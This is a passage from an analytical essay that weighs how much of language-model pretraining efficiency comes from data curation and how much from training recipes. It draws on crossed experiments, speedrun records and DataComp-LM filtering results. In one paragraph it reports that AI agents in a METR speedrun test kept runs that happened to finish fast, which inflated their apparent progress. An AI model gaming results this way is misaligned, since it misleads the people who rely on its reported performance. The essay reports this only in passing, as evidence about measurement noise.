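Patel and Han nevertheless describe the data and recipe gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is 49 scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, one for each pairing of recipe and corpus. They fitted a linear model that predicts each score as an overall mean plus one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. It explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12% contains both noise and interaction, meaning that some recipes do especially well or badly on particular corpora.

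This result compares scores at a fixed compute budget, while a multiplier measures how much less compute is needed to reach a given score. The two lead to the same conclusion only if every model's score rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. In the following invented example, the improved models gain more from extra compute than the old one.

| Model | Score at 10^18 FLOP | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Compute saved in matching the old model's 30 |
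|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old corpus | 27 | 30 | 1× |
| Old recipe, new corpus | 30 | 35 | 10× |
| New recipe, old corpus | 27 | 32 | 2.5× |
| New recipe, new corpus | 30 | 37 | 10× |

The score gains add exactly at both budgets. At 10^19 FLOP, the corpus adds 5 points, the recipe adds 2, and together they add 7. A linear model would explain all of the variance in scores. But the joint compute saving is 10×, while multiplying the separate savings gives 25×. The joint saving is smaller because the new recipe helps at 10^19 FLOP but not at 10^18, and with the better corpus, 10^18 FLOP is already enough to match the old model trained with 10^19.

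Something similar may have happened in the real experiment. The combined 2025 model matched the 2019 baseline at around 7 × 10^17 FLOP, a fifteenth of the baseline's compute, and some recipe changes do little in runs that small. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a scale-dependent change can even do harm at a small compute budget. This would explain the shortfall without assuming that particular recipes conflict with particular corpora, but Patel and Han did not test it. The two improvements could also overlap in what a model learns from them.

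The 88% is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. A linear model with one number for each recipe and one for each corpus would explain about a quarter of the variance in 49 random scores. The unexplained 12% is a share of variance, which is measured in squared points, so the model's typical error is about 35% (the square root of 0.12) of the scores' standard deviation. Some corpora also do badly with almost any recipe. Including them widens the differences between corpora and so raises the share of variance that the additive effects explain, but it provides no evidence about whether the newest recipe and the newest corpus work well together.

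Each cell of the grid had only one seed, so noise and interaction can't be told apart. The estimated interaction in the four corners of the grid is the gain from the new corpus under the new recipe minus the gain from the same corpus under the old recipe. This estimate combines four noisy scores, so if each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points. That much noise could easily hide an interaction as large as the recipe's own effect.

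Other work suggests that the interaction could go the other way, with a better corpus making a better recipe more valuable and the joint gain exceeding the product of the separate gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear among carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. It recommends comparing architectures on strong data, because models then learn more skills within the same budget and their differences show. The 1.3-billion-parameter runs used about 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest, so both results may be right at their own scales.

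### Ten sets of questions as a yardstick

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard way of running existing tests of school science, common sense and factual knowledge. Its ten tasks include MMLU, which has questions on 57 subjects. The model sees five worked examples before each question. Small models handle lettered options poorly, so the standard also provides a "cloze" format, in which the evaluator puts each possible answer after the question and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The standard also specifies how to correct for length, because a long answer is usually less probable than a short one.

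These details can change a score more than many training improvements do. Gu and colleagues found published scores of 60.2 and 78.6 for Llama3-8B on the same science test, the lower from the cloze format and the higher from lettered options. A fixed standard prevents this confusion when comparing models, but it doesn't make the ten tasks a fair sample of what people want from a language model.

The Pile did poorly against OpenWebText because the ten tasks barely test the ability to read the patents and parliamentary proceedings among The Pile's 22 sources. UltraFineWeb was built with a method that selects text for its effect on model performance, so some of its 12-fold advantage could come from a close match with this kind of test.

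Several of the tasks also give little information at this scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used the same ten tasks to test how well small experiments predict the best corpus for a one-billion-parameter model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, distinguished good corpora from bad with very little compute. HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande did so only above some compute threshold, and BoolQ was nearly useless until the largest runs. Those runs used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, 70 times Patel and Han's top budget, so a few of the tasks in Patel and Han's average may have contributed mainly noise.

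A commenter on Patel and Han's essay argued that some form of perplexity would have been the better metric. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of 13 of its base models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the logarithm of perplexity on this text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This measure can show a change of pace among very strong models, which easy multiple-choice questions could not do, but it favours corpora that contain a lot of code.

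The result can depend just as heavily on which held-out text the researcher picks. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's own models with open ones by their loss per byte of text, a unit that removes differences between tokenizers. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it puts the saving at 48× on private code, 45× on research papers and 127× on mathematical reasoning. Against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the savings on the same texts are 47×, 35× and 15×. The savings vary too much across texts for a single multiplier to describe either comparison well. Mathematical reasoning shows the largest saving against DeepSeek's model and the smallest against NVIDIA's, presumably in part because the developers chose different training data.

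### Tuning, seeds and the NeoX result

In Patel and Han's recipe comparison, GPT-NeoX, a later open recipe, had a better OLMES score than GPT-2 at every budget from 10^17 to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but fell behind at 10^19. NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Patel and Han suspect noise in the OLMES score, which is plausible because loss is the steadier measure. They also had to extrapolate to get multipliers for NeoX and the Pile, so those two figures are less certain than the rest. Neither is used to calculate the 12.0 or the 3.7, because NeoX and the Pile both come from the middle of the period.

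The episode does show how easily noise could hide a recipe gain. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, scores from repeated runs of a one-billion-parameter model on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on most tasks. An average over ten tasks should vary less. But in the invented example, where the improved curves mostly rise by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a one-point error changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6. That would matter a great deal for a recipe gain of 3.7 but little for a data gain of 12.

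Limited tuning adds an error that more seeds would not remove. Patel and Han kept the batch size fixed and focused on tuning the peak learning rate. If the older recipes needed different settings at these sizes, the experiment made them look worse than they were and exaggerated the recipe gain. OLMo-2 used small-model settings from its own developers, which could also exaggerate the gain. A batch size that suited GPT-2 better than OLMo-2 would instead hide some of it. Patel and Han's re-creation of the GPT-3 recipe, which isn't quite the same as the original, also had sudden gradient spikes on the Pile.

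The net effect of these problems is hard to judge. Data's lead is probably large enough to remain despite them, since an even split would require the true recipe multiplier to be 12 instead of 3.7. But the estimate of data's share, 66%, is too imprecise for its second digit to mean much.

### Improvements outside the grid

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is far below the 3× a year for pretraining that Patel and Han take from Anson Ho's work. Over six years, the lower rate compounds to 15× and the higher one to more than 700×. Patel and Han accept that their experiment missed many gains, and the omissions affect both the recipe and data sides of the split.

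Patel and Han tested no synthetic text, no material written by paid experts and no major new sources, so their data multiplier mainly measures curation. The experiment also captured almost none of the benefit of newer corpora being larger, since even OpenWebText is large enough for a full run of 10^19 FLOP without repetition. Patel and Han expect even the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at higher budgets. They also suspect that large models need less careful filtering, which would reduce the data gain.

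The most important omission on the recipe side is work that makes large runs possible. Patel and Han warn against concluding from their numbers that model research mattered little, because they think its main contribution was making more compute usable. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) gives examples. Inside a Transformer, attention compares tokens by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. As models grow, those products can become so large that training turns unstable. Normalizing the queries and keys first prevents this. It barely changes the loss of a small model but is vital for a large one. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model must read for each new token, allowing much longer contexts, but it does not save training FLOP. Mixture-of-experts designs make models with trillions of parameters practical.

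A compute multiplier measured at 10^19 FLOP captures little or none of the benefit of such changes. It's also unclear how much credit they should get. If the old recipe fails completely at 10^25 FLOP, no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one, and the multiplier at that scale is infinite or undefined. The same essay suggests that most bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and grow worse with scale. If so, a larger experiment would show recipe multipliers that rise with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two explanations for rapid software progress, better data and scale-dependent algorithms. Patel and Han's design is well suited to testing the first but poorly suited to testing the second.

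Patel and Han's small recipe gain of 3.7× agrees with one independent guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the correction to model sizes, at probably less than 10×, or roughly 30% a year. That includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, which Patel and Han did not test. Without it, the guess falls to between 3× and 5×, a range that includes their result. But the guess rests partly on the same kind of small experiment, so the agreement is only weak evidence about larger runs.

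Newer recipes may also save more than the ones in the grid. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested Transformers that gain layers during training. Compared with a standard Transformer, the method reduced compute by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21. At the larger budget, the model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. If the two figures can be combined, dividing 20 by 1.8 leaves a factor of about 11 for all the other differences between a 2020 training run and a 2026 one, including the corpus, the optimizer and a better balance of parameters and tokens.

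### What a better run would change

Patel and Han call for running the experiment at larger scale. A run at 10^21 FLOP uses as much compute as a hundred runs at 10^19, so an experimenter would have to choose which combinations to run. The full grid of 49 is good for spotting an odd recipe or corpus, but the split between data and recipe depends on the four corners. Running twelve seeds in each corner would take 48 runs, one fewer than the single-seed grid. If one score has a standard deviation of 1 point, this would reduce the standard deviation of the interaction from 2 points to about 0.6. Repeating the four corners at several budgets would show whether the combined gain falls short of the product everywhere or only where the new recipe has too little compute to be useful.

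Scoring can improve without additional training. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer often predicts the best corpus at least as well as the share of questions it gets right. Probability changes gradually, so it shows progress before the model's answers change. With this measure, two programming tests went from nearly useless to identifying the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, although two mathematics tests did not improve similarly. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, recommends dropping noisy subtasks and averaging results over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An experimenter could report separate data shares for general knowledge, programming and a few fixed private texts, since a single average would hide important differences between them.

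Older recipes also need to be tuned as thoroughly as newer ones, including their batch size. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate set of training rules for each architecture, then checked their fitted curve with a run at eight times the largest budget used for the fit. The same check would be useful for a crossed design, because a multiplier read from a smooth curve depends less on one lucky score than a multiplier based on the first score to reach the target.

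The experiment should also include a wider range of corpora. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of a corpus to measure how deduplication, filtering and rewriting by a language model alter scaling curves. Training models on a few such versions with both an old and a new recipe would add synthetic text to the comparison and keep it separate from curation. The experimenter would have to add the compute spent on rewriting to the training compute, or the synthetic corpus would look more efficient than it is.

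## Reading the split from public training records

A crossed experiment takes dozens of training runs. Public leaderboards allow a rougher estimate with less compute, because contributors log each improvement as they add it. If one entry changes only the corpus and the others change only the recipe, the ratio of training times before and after each entry gives the speedup from that change. Dividing the logarithm of that speedup by the logarithm of the total speedup gives the change's share.

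### The nanochat table

Andrej Karpathy keeps such a table for nanochat, his open training project. Contributors compete on "time to GPT-2", the hours that eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565. CORE combines results from 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes document the first five runs. The sixth was still the latest entry on 21 June 2026, according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the repository.

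| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Speed-up over previous entry | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | | |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04× | 7% |
| 5 February | Larger batch | 2.76 | 1.05× | 9% |
| 3 March | FineWeb-Edu replaced by ClimbMix | 2.02 | 1.37× | 51% |
| 9 March | Changes found by AI agents | 1.80 | 1.12× | 19% |
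| 14 March | More changes found by AI agents | 1.65 | 1.09× | 14% |

ClimbMix is a mixture of web text from NVIDIA. Switching to it gave a larger gain than the other four steps put together, including the 9 March entry, for which Latent Space counts about 20 separate changes:

$$\text{data share} = \frac{\log(2.76/2.02)}{\log(3.04/1.65)} = \frac{\log 1.37}{\log 1.84} \approx 51\%$$

The result depends heavily on where the count starts and stops. The data share was 76% on 3 March, but it is zero if the count starts the next day. Six weeks is also a short part of a seven-year history, and the January model already had a modern recipe and a carefully filtered corpus.

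The table measures hours, but the data share is defined here in terms of FLOP, which can be estimated from the log. Dividing training tokens by the stated ratio of tokens to parameters gives about 730 million parameters for the 24-layer model and 918 million for the 26-layer one. By the 6ND rule, the January run then took about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP and the 5 February run about 4.2 × 10^19. Compute rose by 9% between the two runs, but training time fell by 9% because 8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations. The first ClimbMix run took about 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP, a saving of 1.37×, the same as the saving in time. By 9 March compute had fallen to about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Over those five entries, the corpus accounts for 60% of the gain in hours but nearly all of the net gain in FLOP.

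In the 3 March entry, Karpathy changed the corpus, but he also went back from 26 layers to 24, raised the ratio of tokens to parameters from 8.25 to 9.5, and trained a new tokenizer on the new text. The best ratio for nanochat is about 10.5, so the new run was slightly better balanced. This is a minor worry because performance changes slowly near the best ratio.

Noise near the threshold is a bigger problem. Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times with identical settings, and three of the seven scores fell below GPT-2's. The average, 0.2571, was only 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, while the standard deviation across runs was about 0.005. Without the best run, the average would have fallen below GPT-2's score. The log gives only one score for each of the three earlier entries, with margins of 0.001 to 0.004, so any of them could have passed the threshold by chance.

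The next entry has the opposite error. Its five runs averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, well above the target, so a shorter run might have been enough. Karpathy did not shorten it further because the validation loss had barely improved, from 0.7185 to 0.7181. Judged by CORE alone, the agents' changes probably account for more than a 1.12× gain, which would lower the data share. Validation loss can't show how much the switch to ClimbMix helped, though, because the validation text changed along with the training text.

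Before ClimbMix, Karpathy had tested FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo data as replacements, each with a negative result. The DCLM failure is striking because the DataComp-LM project produced both CORE and the DCLM corpus, and reported a tenfold gain for the corpus. A newer or more celebrated corpus therefore isn't automatically better. The replacements may have failed partly because Karpathy had tuned nanochat's settings on FineWeb-Edu, which would put any other corpus at a disadvantage. Also, 1.37× is the best result from several attempts, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate it.

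A log also records only one order in which changes were adopted. The order mattered a great deal in Patel and Han's crossed experiment, but the nanochat table can't show whether it mattered for nanochat. Training the 14 March recipe on FineWeb-Edu would provide the missing comparison and cost roughly $40 a run.

### A contest that excludes data

The NanoGPT speedrun is an older contest with a stricter rule about data. Contributors train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text, again on eight H100s. The text and the target loss are fixed, so no one can set a record by using a better corpus, but contributors may change how they present the text to the model. One entry, credited to an AI agent called Station, added a phase of training on shorter sequences, which counts as a change to the training recipe, not the data.

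METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 training-speed records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speed-up. In June, Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds, which brings the total speed-up to about 35×, none of it from better data.

METR also classified the records by where their main idea came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for more than half of the total speedup. The first 20 records were almost all imports or adaptations, as contributors caught up with published research. The speedrun therefore roughly repeats, in a shorter time, the progress in training recipes since GPT-2, with some newer inventions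 added at the end.

The speedrun also raises a problem for the crossed experiment. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that savings other than FLOP account for only about 1.1× of the speed-up. That leaves a recipe multiplier of roughly 28×, compared with the 3.7× that Patel and Han measured. The compute levels are similar: the speedrun's starting model took around 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and Patel and Han's largest budget was 10^19. If 28× is the right recipe multiplier, a data multiplier of 12× would be 43% of the total instead of 66%.

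There are good reasons not to make that substitution outright. The speedrun measures loss, while the crossed experiment used benchmark questions. Contributors have also spent two years tuning for one model size and one target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. But the gains look only slightly smaller in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, so at least some of the tricks work on larger models. Patel and Han's newest recipe, OLMo-2, lacks the Muon optimizer, which came out of the speedrun and has since been used in large models such as Kimi K2. Their 3.7× therefore probably understates what the best available recipe could do at that scale.

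Speedrun records are noisy too, and a list of best results hides the noise. METR (2026) returned to the contest in July and had AI agents try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. The running-best curves for two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, showed steady progress, but it disappeared when METR retested the models' final code. The agents had kept whichever runs happened to finish fast. The contest guards against this by requiring a statistical test for each new record (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*).

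A separate optimizer track is narrower still, since entrants may change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some other settings. Its score is the number of training steps, which removes the problem of wall-clock time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 after some 10,000 runs, a further gain of about 2% from this part of the recipe.

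### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Both contests start from recent code, while Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) covers the whole period. OpenAI's training run for the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and the January nanochat run cost $73, a fall of roughly 600×. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, gives a rough split.

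The training records allow a partial check, because the cost of a run depends on how many operations it takes, what fraction of the chips' peak speed it uses, and how much peak speed a dollar buys.

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{utilisation} \times \text{peak FLOP per dollar}}$$

The compute figures for 2026 are reliable, but those for 2019 are less certain. The 2026 nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to its log, which is about half of what eight H100s could do in three hours at peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. For GPT-2 in 2019, Gundlach cites Karpathy's claim that the model trained on 100 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to 9 × 10^20 FLOP. A rented TPU v3 device had a peak of about 420 trillion operations a second and cost $8 an hour, so OpenAI would have used around 11% of the peak speed it paid for.

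| Source of the saving | Byrnes's figure | From the training records |
|---|---|---|
| More peak speed per dollar | 6× | 6.3× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| Fewer operations | 40× (5× algorithms, 8× data) | 21× |
| Total | 600× | about 590× |

Byrnes's hardware factor is well supported. He took it from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in price, and rental prices are consistent with it. Gundlach gets about 11× for hardware, but he uses a peak H100 speed that applies only when the chip can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Ordinary training can't do that, and halving the speed brings his estimate close to Byrnes's.

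The other two rows have similar products, 100 and 94, but their individual values differ. Gundlach thinks his token count for GPT-2's training could be off by a factor of three either way. Operations would fall by 62× if the count were 300 billion and by 7× if it were 33 billion. Byrnes's 40× is within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

Byrnes only guessed at the split of the 40× into 5× and 8×, and Gundlach argues for a smaller data factor. GPT-2's corpus held something like 10 billion tokens, so training on 100 billion tokens meant about ten passes over the same text. The January nanochat run used only 8.8 billion tokens, which a corpus the size of GPT-2's could have supplied without repetition. Much of the saving therefore came from a change in the training recipe, to a smaller model trained for a much shorter time. Gundlach suspects that better text at a fixed corpus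 size contributed 2× to 4×.

If operations fell 21× in total, his range puts the data share between 23% and 46%, while Byrnes's 8× would make it 68%. Patel and Han's data multiplier of 12 was measured at a similar scale, and it makes 8× seem more plausible than Gundlach's figures suggest. But it leaves only 1.8× of the 21× for the recipe, which is hard to believe given the speedrun. Either the token count for GPT-2 is too low or the two gains overlap, as they did in the crossed experiment.

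### Developers' own figures

Developers know how much compute each new generation saves, and could in principle publish how much of that saving comes from data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves by about 4× a year. He said frontier companies regularly find improvements worth around 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. His examples are changes to the architecture and better ways of running a model on its hardware. He doesn't mention data, although some of these gains may well come from it.

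Byrnes doubts the total and suspects double counting. Amodei's guess of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, although he meant the current rate and thought earlier progress was slower. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, drop to 40% when it buys a larger cluster, and then work its way back to 60%. Its engineers would have achieved a 1.5× gain, but an outsider who already counts the larger cluster as extra compute should record no software progress. Including such gains in the total would make data's share look smaller than it is.

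## How filtering, deduplication and mixing save compute

Training on a token from a cookie notice takes as much compute as training on a token from a chemistry lesson. Curation saves compute by removing text that teaches a model little, so that a shorter run gives the same result. Developers usually first extract text from web pages, then use rules to discard obvious junk, remove repeated passages, pick the best remaining pages with a small classifier, and finally decide how much of each source to include.

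The fullest public measurements of these steps come from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a contest that fixes the training recipe and lets entrants change only the corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues supplied 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text and ran 416 experiments of their own, at budgets from 2.0 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Their main score is CORE, which nanochat later adopted. On their scale 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so nanochat's target of 0.2565 would be 25.65.

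### Turning a score gain into a compute multiplier

Most results on curation are differences in score at a fixed compute budget. Converting them into compute savings requires a scaling curve, which shows how much extra compute would have raised the score. Li and colleagues published the scores needed to plot such curves. Their best corpus is DCLM-Baseline, and C4 and RefinedWeb are older extracts of Common Crawl.

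| Corpus | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^20 | 9.4 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 37.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 15.1 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 18.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

At the largest of these budgets, DCLM-Baseline leads C4 by 7.7 points. By luck, the conversion is easy. C4 scored 37.1 with 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and DCLM-Baseline scored the same 37.1 with 9.4 × 10^20, so the data multiplier is

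$$\frac{5.7 \times 10^{21}}{9.4 \times 10^{20}} \approx 6.1$$

Scores seldom match so neatly. RefinedWeb's 39.7 falls between two points on DCLM-Baseline's curve, 37.1 and 44.8. Drawing a straight line between them, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the budget at which DCLM-Baseline would have scored 39.7:

$$C^* = 9.4 \times 10^{20} \times \left(\frac{5.7 \times 10^{21}}{9.4 \times 10^{20}}\right)^{\frac{39.7 - 37.1}{44.8 - 37.1}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}$$

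The multiplier over RefinedWeb is therefore about 3.3.

The curves rise by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so an error of half a point, the standard deviation Karpathy found across repeated nanochat runs, changes a multiplier by about 12%. The direction of the comparison matters more. The multiplier is about 8× instead of 6.1× when based on how much compute C4 would need to reach DCLM-Baseline's 44.8, but this requires extending C4's curve well past its last run.

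At the two middle budgets, the multiplier over C4 is only about 3.7. Li and colleagues tested many of the individual steps at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. At that scale, a one-point gain is equivalent to using about 1.2× as much compute, and a three-point gain to using a little under 2× as much.

### How one corpus can be worth 3×, 6× or 10×

Gundlach and colleagues cite two figures from DataComp-LM, 10× for DCLM-Baseline and at most 3× between most older web corpora at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, but the two have different baselines. On the published scores, RefinedWeb matches C4 with about half the compute. Dolma and RedPajama, which mix web text with curated sources, score between those two at the largest budget. DCLM-Baseline scores well above all four, and its compute multiplier depends on which corpus it replaces.

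| What DCLM-Baseline replaces | Score at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 39.7 | 3.3× |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 4.2× |
| Dolma | 38.2 | 4.7× |
| RedPajama | 37.8 | 5.1× |
| C4 | 37.1 | 6.1× |
| C4, trained at a lower learning rate | 34.2 | 11× |

The last row shows one way to reach a figure near 10. C4 scored 34.2 in an earlier round of runs, before a wider search for good settings. Comparing that score with DCLM-Baseline's later curve nearly doubles the multiplier, but the extra gain comes from the learning rate, not the text.

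Comparisons with finished models give similar figures. The DCLM-Baseline model that scored 44.8 had 7 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens. It narrowly beat Falcon-7B, which trained on a trillion tokens and used about 7 times the compute, and it also beat OLMo-7B, which used over 14 times the compute. DataComp-LM's headline results also compare against finished models. For example, its model matched Llama 3 8B on the average of 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. These results fairly describe what a developer could save in 2024, but the models also differed in recipe, so the whole saving can't be attributed to better data.

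The data share depends just as much on the baseline. With the recipe multiplier of 3.7 from the crossed experiment, data would account for 48% of the gain if the old corpus is RefinedWeb, 58% if it is C4, and 65% if it is the badly tuned C4. These figures are only illustrative, because the recipe multiplier comes from much smaller runs. I trust the 3× to 6× range for DCLM-Baseline and think 10× is too high for the corpus alone.

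### Extraction and rules

Common Crawl provides web pages as HTML and as ready-made text that keeps nearly everything on the page. In one example from Li and colleagues, the text of a 1990 newspaper list of flea markets has far more lines of site menus and subscription links than of article. The ready-made text averages 2,824 tokens a page, compared with 1,329 for text from Resiliparse, a program that strips out menus and notices.

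Switching to resiliparse raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1 at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, with the same rules applied afterwards. This is equivalent to using about 2× the compute, a large gain for a step that involves no machine learning. A stricter program, trafilatura, reached 24.5 but was eight times slower. C4, RedPajama and Dolma all used the ready-made files, which probably explains part of why they scored lower.

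Extractors also differ in how much good text they lose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus that NVIDIA built for very long training runs. On 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, the extractor jusText recovered 104 billion high-quality tokens, compared with 80 billion for trafilatura. Test scores hardly changed, so the benefit was a larger corpus of similar quality.

Rules then discard pages based on simple counts, such as length, proportion of symbols or number of repeated lines. Li and colleagues adopted RefinedWeb's rules because that corpus outperformed three others, but its lead was also partly due to better extraction.

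Su and colleagues tested the rules more directly, with 8-billion-parameter models that each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained with the rules applied to every page scored 54.1 on MMLU and averaged 60.9 on the other tasks, compared with 55.5 and 60.3 for the model trained without them. The rules removed 18% of the high-quality text for no clear benefit. Applying them only to low-quality pages gave the best MMLU score, 57.5, and an average of 60.6 on the other tasks. Chance may explain some of these differences, but the rules seem to add little once a classifier is sorting the pages.

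### Deduplication

Agency news stories, licence texts and product descriptions appear on thousands of sites. Exact deduplication finds identical documents by comparing a short fingerprint of each. But many copies differ in a date or a header, so developers also look for near-duplicates.

The standard method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of overlapping five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash gives every document a series of random fingerprints, designed so that two documents agree on any one of them with probability s. The program sorts the fingerprints into b groups of r and flags a pair of documents if they agree on a whole group:

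$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Li and colleagues used 93 groups of 15, which gives a 96% chance of detecting a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and a 4% chance of detecting a pair with a similarity of 0.6.

Other methods find repeated passages inside documents that are otherwise different. A suffix array sorts all the passages in a corpus so that repeats are next to each other, which exposes any repeated run of 50 tokens or more. A Bloom filter keeps a compressed record of the sequences it has seen. The version used for DCLM-Baseline drops a paragraph if more than 80% of its 13-token sequences are already in the record. Li and colleagues compared these methods on a pool of 76 billion tokens, training each model on about 28 billion of them.

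| Deduplication | Text removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
| Exact | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| Exact and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Exact, MinHash and suffix array | 41% | 26.8 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |

The best results are 2.1 points above no deduplication, equivalent to a compute saving of about 1.5×. The three older methods gained 1.3, 0.9 and 1.9 points separately but only 2.1 together, less than their sum of 4.1, because they remove many of the same copies. Exact deduplication followed by MinHash did worse than either alone, which is hard to explain except as noise, so the 1.5× figure is rough.

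Semantic deduplication also removes pages that say nearly the same thing in different words. A model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program groups similar pages and discards the closest neighbours. Li and colleagues tried this on about 100 million pages and removed a quarter of the data, and the score fell from 27.5 to 27.1. They suspect that the choice of embedding model matters a lot. It's also possible that a second explanation of photosynthesis in different words is useful, even though an exact copy isn't.

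DCLM-Baseline is full of near-duplicates. Its makers deduplicated it in 100 separate portions, so copies in different portions survived, and a MinHash pass over the whole corpus would remove 85% of the documents. Models trained on it still do well, probably because a run of 138 billion tokens uses less than 4% of the corpus's 3.8 trillion and seldom includes the same page twice. Longer runs would include more duplicates.

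### Choosing pages with a classifier

Most pages left after these steps are dull rather than junk. To rank them, a developer collects examples of good text and ordinary web text, trains a small model to tell the two apart, and scores every page by the probability that it belongs with the good examples.

For DCLM-Baseline, the good examples were 200,000 documents from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. From the forum, Li and colleagues took questions with their top-rated answers. They used 200,000 random web pages as examples of ordinary text. The classifier, fastText, uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words on a page.

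Keeping the top 10% of pages raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2 at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a compute saving of about 1.7×. More elaborate filters did worse. Asking a 7-billion-parameter language model whether each page would make useful training text gave a score of 28.6. PageRank, which rates a site by the links that point to it, gave 26.1, lower than using no filter.

The choice of good examples for a filter matters more than the choice of classifier. At 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP and the lower learning rate, training on the unfiltered pool gave a score of 38.3, and filtering for instructions and explanations gave 41.0. Filtering for pages resembling Wikipedia gave 35.7, which was worse than not filtering.

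*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, reached a similar result with a different way of ranking pages. Models trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0 across ten tasks, compared with 55.9 for pages resembling Wikipedia and 52.3 for pages resembling code repositories. Selecting pages that resembled the examples used for DCLM-Baseline raised the average to 60.2.

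People can't easily tell which pages will make good training text. Li and colleagues had 16 AI students and professors judge 499 documents. The filter that prompted a language model agreed with them best, yet it chose worse training text than several fastText classifiers. The fastText classifiers that chose the best and worst training text agreed with the annotators about equally well.

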